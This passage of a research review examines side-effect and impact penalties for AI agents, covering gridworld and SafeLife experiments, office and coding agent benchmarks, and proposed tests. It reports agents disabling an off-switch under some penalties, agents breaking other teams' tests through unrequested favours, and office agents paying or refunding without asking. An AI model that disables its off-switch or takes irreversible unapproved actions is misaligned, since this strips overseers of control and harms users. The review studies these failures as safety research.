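| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

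The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, which saves the second agent 90, so the first agent needs to care only one-ninetieth as much about the other as about itself. Large coefficients can do harm, though. In another test, one agent loses 20 points if anybody walks through its garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the garden's owner, the acting agent walks round the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

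All the information about people is in the value functions and their probabilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest getting these by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they have not worked out how to do it realistically. They also point out that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which raises the old problem of units again. If one person reports annoyance on a scale of 1 to 10 and another on a scale of 1 to 1,000, somebody has to decide how to convert between them.

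### Good effects, bad effects and pigeons

Lindner and colleagues divide an ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings. A side-effect penalty is a rough substitute for the second part. Their chemical plant example shows that measuring the size of a change is not enough, so the deviation measure must also include some information about how good or bad the change is. Value functions can express this, but a designer who writes them may make the same kind of mistake that the penalty was meant to prevent.

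Designers usually ask people which of two situations is better. Vaniver, a writer on LessWrong, suggested asking a simpler question, how different the two situations are, and training a system on the answers. Such a system could learn that a broken vase is a bigger change than three disturbed dust marks, which is the comparison that neutral measures get wrong. It would not learn that removing carbon dioxide is good and releasing poison is bad, because the answers don't show which situation is better. Vaniver doubted that the idea would overcome the main obstacles to teaching an AI human values.

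Vaniver also noted that a correct penalty can't make up for a badly wrong task reward. If the penalty for breaking a vase is correctly set at 10 points, but the reward for arriving two seconds early is mistakenly set at 1,000, the robot will break the vase to save the two seconds.

Koen Holtman used a harder comparison to test the idea of setting weights by hand, in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), posted by Krakovna under her username. In his example, an AI controlling a vehicle has to drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about such choices, and Holtman doubted that designers could capture those views by adjusting a few constants in a formula for the options lost by driving over each.

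Turner replied that impact measures have two jobs, stopping an AI from seizing power and preventing ordinary side effects. He thought that only the second, if done fully, would require a model of what pigeons and cats are. Krakovna also accepted that designers would probably need such a model, though she wanted to keep it small. She thought an AI might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world, and then give more weight to states in which the cats are alive. Holtman answered that this would still bring in a great deal of human knowledge, since even someone pressing a button marked "I don't like this" draws on everything they know and want.

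The example also shows a limit of Armstrong's argument from agreement. Nearly everyone ranks a person above a pigeon and a vase above a draught, but people disagree about how many pigeons are worth a cat. A designer can set these close comparisons roughly if mistakes about them are tolerable.

### Why not just learn human values?

On AXRP, Krakovna raised an objection to her own position, similar to Filan's, that if designers need human input anyway, they could simply teach an AI human values. She said she was not certain of the answer.

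Her reply about effort is convincing where a rough comparison is enough. In the examples above, the robot spares the vase if the designer knows that about half of the relevant tasks need it, and the agent returns the key if it cares even slightly about the next user. Neither requires a theory of the good life. The reply is weaker for a powerful AI that can affect thousands of things, because the designer would need many such comparisons. It is also weaker for the method that infers preferences from the state of a room, since that method is already a way of learning values. It taught a robot to harvest apples, which no side-effect penalty would do.

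Krakovna's other reply was that a separate penalty is easier to inspect, even if designers learn it from people. Suppose a penalty assigns 0.01 points to a broken vase and 3 to a scuffed tile. A designer can see the mistake before switching the robot on. If the same mistake is part of a single learned score for whole situations, the designer may discover it only when the vase breaks. This advantage depends on people being able to read the penalty, and one learned by a large neural network would not necessarily be readable.

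The two approaches can also work together. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests using an automatic penalty as the starting point for a learned reward, so that people only have to correct its mistakes. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. A robot at the edge of the pool could ask whether anyone minds about the bucket. That question would replace a detailed model of what the owner cares about, as long as the robot doesn't also ask about trivial effects such as draughts.

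### What language models change

Most of these proposals date from 2018 to 2022, when designers had to write the features themselves or hope that a robot would learn useful ones. Language models have since been trained on large amounts of text in which people complain about broken vases but almost never about displaced air. A designer can now describe a room to a model and ask which changes the people there would probably mind, and roughly how much. The representation and a first set of weights are therefore much easier to obtain, which strengthens Krakovna's reply about the effort required.

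General knowledge doesn't settle every case. A model may have learned that widows keep mementoes but not that this particular bucket is one, so the robot still has to ask. An agent may also have the concept of a side effect and still cause harm, as the coding agents in Chen and colleagues' tests often did.

Turner's argument about shared failure also applies. If one model both chooses the actions and judges their side effects, a single misunderstanding can corrupt both the choice and the judgment. A separate model could judge the side effects, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

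How much of the human concept an AI needs depends on which harm the penalty is meant to prevent. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important safe motivations lead an AI to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour. These motivations apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes, and they don't need to resemble human ones as long as the AI behaves safely. This fits Turner's division between the two jobs of an impact measure. An AI doesn't need an opinion about pigeons and cats to refuse to disable its off-switch, but a household robot has to know something about its owner to protect the right bucket.

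## What the experiments show on the points in dispute

Researchers have mostly tested side-effect penalties in gridworlds, where the designer decides what exists and which change counts as the accident. These tests can show whether a measure gives an agent sensible incentives in a simple case, but they reveal much less about whether it would single out the same accident among thousands of other changes.

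### Can a penalty work without human input?

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in three small worlds with every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures. The measures were relative reachability, attainable utility and reversibility, which only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Training lasted 10,000 episodes per agent. In the table, a score of 0 means the bad behaviour and 1 means the best possible result.

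| World | Bad behaviour | Score with no penalty | Which penalties passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a conveyor belt | Taking the dish before a customer can eat it | 0.8 | All with an inaction or stepwise baseline. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility failed |
| Vase on a conveyor belt | Saving the vase, then putting it back | 0.98 | All with a starting-state or stepwise baseline. Most failed with the inaction baseline |
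| Box in the way | Pushing it into a corner for good | 0 | Relative reachability and attainable utility with every baseline. Crude reversibility always failed |

Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline, but only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents an accident. In the other two worlds, an agent with no penalty behaved well most of the time, so those tests show that a well-designed penalty can avoid causing new problems.

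A fourth world contained an off-switch that the agent could disable. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost abilities, but not when it also counted gained ones. This supports Turner's reason for counting gains, though Krakovna and colleagues note that counting them can also discourage useful changes.

None of these penalties refers to human preferences, but the researchers used such preferences to choose $\lambda$. In each world they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored highest on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which was hidden from the agent. The experiments therefore show that a suitable $\lambda$ existed, but not how a designer without access to that score would find it. The agents also had a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if they did nothing, and the impact measure compared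 every pair of states, which is impractical in a larger world.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation with 30 uninformative auxiliary reward functions, each made by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. Their five test worlds gave the agent an incentive to trap a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The agents generally completed their tasks and avoided these side effects without being told what counted as a side effect.

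The exception was an agent that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world. It failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch has a benefit only later, when the agent would have been shut down. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, then with the discount used in these experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 under a one-step comparison and 250 under a comparison with actually being shut down.

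In the crate world, five random rewards were enough to discourage the agent from trapping the crate. If an agent's prospects on different goals were unrelated, a designer might have to generate an enormous number of rewards before one happened to have this effect. The result therefore supports Turner's view that most goals depend on the same abilities.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the crate is almost the only thing in that world that can change, so nearly any random reward will depend on where it is. The designer had already left out the air, the dust and the scratches on the floor. Armstrong had warned that designers leave such things out without noticing. These gridworlds therefore favour the claim that a neutral measure can work once somebody has chosen a short list of variables, but they do not test Filan's objection, which is about that choice.

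### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test world based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds like this one.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The earlier gridworlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect each. SafeLife has billions of states, and one disturbance can spread into many. The agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones, and it can damage patterns of green cells in the process. Its reward did not depend on the green cells. The researchers measured side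 effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

Learning the agent's prospects on a random number for each of billions of states would have taken far too much practice, so the researchers used one auxiliary reward and built it in stages:

1. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps and collected pictures of the game.
2. A neural network learned to compress each picture into a single number, from which a second network tried to redraw the picture. That number became the auxiliary reward.
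3. The agent practised for a million steps to learn how high it could push the number from different situations.
4. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing how high it could push the number. The researchers raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared this agent with one that had no penalty and one that was penalized for each cell that differed from the starting state.

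| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty | Simple penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than attainable utility |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than attainable utility |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |
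| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

In the three tasks without yellow cells, the simple penalty protected the green patterns at least reasonably well. Almost nothing in those levels changes unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells comes close to counting damaged green ones. The penalty also made the agent less useful by penalizing harmless changes, such as moving a crate that the agent could easily move back.

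Yellow cells are SafeLife's closest equivalent to air molecules, since they change constantly and nobody minds. The simple penalty failed completely in the tests with yellow cells, while attainable utility did well, which supports measuring abilities over counting changes. But the simple penalty also used the starting state as its baseline, so it penalized the agent for yellow cells that appeared by themselves. A fairer test would use the stepwise baseline for both measures.

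In two of the four tasks, the penalised agent earned more reward than the unpenalised one, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce an agent's reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which makes the fall in side effects harder to interpret. In the yellow-cell task, for example, the penalised agent finished in about two thirds of the time, so it had less time to do damage. Finishing sooner can't be the whole explanation, because in the task with more green cells the penalised agent took longer (about 780 steps against 472) and still did less damage.

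The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main comparison, the penalised agent caused 28% as many side effects as the unpenalised one, but in a separate set of runs on the easiest task it caused just over half as many, and results depended on which random levels the agent got. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When the researchers trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to rise, though they stayed below the unpenalised agent's level. The range of $\lambda$ was also limited, because the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

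In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward was enough to reduce side effects, but using four or eight gave worse results. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because more rewards had helped in the gridworlds. If nearly all goals draw on the same abilities, averaging over several should give at least as good a measure as using one. Errors in learning each goal might explain the result, but the study did not establish the cause. Until the cause is known, the success with a single reward is weak support for the idea that one measure of power works for nearly all goals.

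### Did the compression or the penalty do the work?

As a partial check, the researchers replaced the learned compression with a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels. In the yellow-cell task, the agent with the random sum earned as much reward as the agent with the learned compression, and it cut side effects by 48%, compared with 61% for the other agent. In the other three tasks, it did little to reduce side effects. So an ability penalty can work with an almost meaningless reward, but it worked more reliably with a reward that reflected the structure of the scene.

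The check changed $\lambda$ as well as the compression. According to the study's list of settings, $\lambda$ was 0.001 for the random sum and 0.1 for the compression, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the compression. These values don't show which penalty was stronger, because the two rewards may be on different scales.

The compression is a kind of automatic coarse-graining that keeps whatever best distinguishes one picture from another, without human labels. This suits SafeLife, where the pictures contain little except coloured cells and the green patterns take up a fair part of the screen. Pictures from a household robot's camera might differ mostly in the lighting and the robot's position. A single number summarising each picture could be almost the same whether a vase in the corner was whole or broken, and the penalty would then give the robot no reason to avoid breaking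 it.

Two further agents would help to separate the explanations. One would keep the compression but be penalized whenever the compressed number itself changed, with no measure of ability. If it did as well as the original agent, the compression probably accounts for most of the original's performance. The other would use many different random sums, with $\lambda$ tuned as carefully for them as for the compression. If it matched the original, the learned description would matter less than it now seems to.

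### A vat with somebody inside

Later work has extended the method to cases where the right action is destructive. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* draws on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent must reach a goal on a small grid, and smashing a vat can open a shorter route. The side-effect penalty uses random rewards and the stepwise inaction baseline, much like the penalties in the earlier gridworlds, but it counts only losses.

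| Situation | No penalty | Neutral penalty | Neutral penalty and a term for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat: how often it stays whole | 4% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Person in the vat: how often they get out | 99% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

The agent with no penalty rescued the person by accident when it smashed the vat, which stood on the shortest path to its goal. With the neutral penalty, the agent walked round the vat and left the person inside. The penalty worked as designed, since the agent could reach the goal without smashing anything. It treated the two vats alike because the difference between them matters only to somebody who cares about the person.

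The extra term contains little information about human values. It uses the same random rewards, but measures how well an agent in the trapped person's position could do on them. A person in a vat can do very little, so smashing the vat greatly improves their prospects. The designers had to specify which object was a person and that this person's prospects counted, but not what the person wanted.

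This is good evidence that a small amount of the right information can correct a neutral penalty. But the information was easy to use in this grid, because the agent could find out what being trapped is like by walking into a vat itself, and it had the same abilities as the other person. The designers also had to choose weights, and when they gave both the penalty and the extra term a weight of 1, the penalty could be too weak to stop the agent from smashing empty vats for a shortcut.

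A better test would be to put something else in the vat, such as a toy, a pigeon or a second robot, and see how much the designers had to specify before the agent treated each one as people would.

### What software agents need

Designers can more easily choose what to track in software, because people have already divided it into files, messages and records. A program can list everything an agent changed in an office calendar, because the calendar has no physical details such as air molecules to account for.

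*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tests small language models that handle email, meetings, contacts and tasks in a simulated office. A program replays the model's actions and fails the model if it changed any record outside the goal. This check is nearly value-neutral because a change to any unrelated record counts, whatever the record contains. It works because the designers specified exactly what each task requires. One open model changed unrelated records in 10% of tasks. After training on correct examples, it completed more than 99% of tasks of the same kind.

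Another check depends on human judgement, because the designers labelled each tool by its consequences. The model must ask before using a tool whose effects nobody can undo. Moving a meeting can be undone, but sending an email can't, because the recipients will have read it. A measure of changes to the mailbox would record only one more message.

Training on these labels did not carry over well to new tools. In a simulated online shop, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 7 times in 547 tasks. Five trained versions each did so between 19 and 64 times, though most completed more tasks than the untrained model. One version was given tool descriptions that stated each tool's effect, and it still made 19 such mistakes, compared with 24 for a version trained the same way without those statements.

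Kovalenko and Redchych also trained a model to prefer careful steps over careless ones. It made 5 of these mistakes, against 24 for a comparison model, but its success rate in the shop was 67% instead of 84%. So the tradeoff between safety and usefulness appeared even with harms that people had labelled. The training subtracted no impact penalty, so the results show how well an agent uses information about consequences and don't compare impact measures.

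*The Helpful Agent Problem* did use a penalty. Its agents work on shared code and lose points for each failed test that belongs to a team that isn't there to object. People wrote those tests, so the penalty covers harms they had named and ignores all other changes. It cut the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also did favours in fewer tasks (70.5% instead of 77.5%). These figures come from 20 runs with one model. Without a penalty, the harmful share ranged from 0% to 75% across models and conditions, so a model's default behaviour can affect this share more than the penalty did.

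One task shows why the size of a change is a poor guide to its side effects. An agent needed a larger page size for its service. Its colleague could either raise the limit that all services shared, which broke another team's work, or add a separate limit for that service. Raising the shared limit can mean editing a single number, while the safe solution adds a setting and makes the service read it. A penalty on the number of lines changed would give the colleague no reason to choose the safe solution and might favour the harmful one.

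The study also tested a rule much closer to strict neutrality, which barred agents from making any change their own task didn't need. Favours stopped completely, and so did the harm they caused. But the agents that needed help could no longer finish their tasks, because the reviewer who would normally have approved their requests was unavailable. This fits Shah's expectation that a neutral restriction strong enough to be safe will often prevent useful work.

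Information about earlier damage worked better than either restriction. When the agents learned which change had broken which test, the harmful share fell to 20.7%, and they did favours in 87% of the tasks. The agents with the penalty also received some information about the damage, so the study can't fully separate the effect of losing points from the effect of knowing why they were lost.

Overman and Bayati keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the random rewards with other models' judgements. In one test, these judgements covered matters such as harm and honesty. Other recent benchmarks also define the failures they measure. Kovalenko and Redchych cite two examples from 2026. *ClawsBench* found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs by office agents, and a study by Li found that leading agents often repeated an action when they were unsure whether the first attempt had worked.

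These results favour adding information about values, but they don't show that a neutral penalty would have done worse, because none of the studies tested one that measured change or ability across the whole system. A direct comparison would give the same agents the same coding tasks under three penalties. The first would penalise each changed line, the second lost abilities and the third each failed test. Researchers would then count the harms that none of the penalties covered.

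### A test with irrelevant variables

The most useful missing experiment would be to take a world in which a value-neutral penalty protects a vase, add irreversible changes that nobody cares about, and see when the penalty stops protecting the vase.

The robot that has to cross a room gives a precise prediction. As before, the straight path scores 45 and breaks the vase, and the detour scores 43. Now let both routes disturb the same number $n$ of dust marks. With relative reachability, and the robot's own position left out, the scores are

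$$45 - \lambda\big(1 - 2^{-(n+1)}\big) \ \text{ for the straight path}, \qquad 43 - \lambda\big(1 - 2^{-n}\big) \ \text{ for the detour}.$$

The robot takes the detour if $\lambda$ is above $2^{n+2}$ and the detour still scores more than zero.

| Marks disturbed on each route | Values of $\lambda$ that protect the vase |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any above 4 |
| 1 | 8 to 86 |
| 2 | 16 to 57 |
| 3 | 32 to 49 |
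| 4 | None |

Four dust marks are enough to make the penalty useless, even though both routes disturb the same number of them. The experiment should therefore run twice, once with $\lambda$ fixed at a value that worked in the clean room and once with $\lambda$ retuned for each number of marks. If the vase survives only with retuning, the designer still needs a way to recognise the right behaviour.

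Marks that the robot could disturb but leaves alone should also matter for attainable utility with random rewards. If the robot can reach $N$ states, the best of their random numbers averages $N/(N+1)$. Breaking the vase halves the number of reachable states, and the scaled penalty, leaving out travel time, is about

$$\frac{1}{N+2}.$$

With only the vase in the room, $N$ is 2 and the penalty is 0.25. Adding ten marks that neither route touches raises $N$ to 2,048 and lowers the penalty to about 0.0005, because with so many states to choose from, the robot can find one that scores almost as well without the vase. The designer cannot always compensate by raising $\lambda$ five hundredfold. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. Relative reachability, by contrast, gives breaking the vase a penalty of 0.5 in both rooms.

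The same world should contain an off-switch. Being switched off would stop the agent from achieving almost any goal, so the penalty for disabling the switch should stay large however many marks there are. If the marks removed the protection for the vase but not for the switch, the result would support both Turner's case for using neutral measures against power-seeking and Filan's case against relying on them for ordinary accidents. If the vase also stayed protected over a wide range of marks without retuning, that would be strong evidence against the degrees-of-freedom problem.

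Researchers could then repeat the test with a learned compression like the one in SafeLife, making the marks faint in one version and conspicuous in another. If the compression ignored only the faint marks, it would be selecting by visibility. Finally, the designer would tell the agent that the vase matters more than a mark, but set the weight much too low in some runs and much too high in others. The range of weights that still protected the vase would show how much information about values the penalty needs.

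For software agents, log entries, timestamps and temporary files could take the place of dust. Almost every action changes some of them, and hardly anyone minds. Researchers could add thousands of these changes to an ordinary office task and test whether a neutral penalty still stops the agent from deleting the only copy of a contract.
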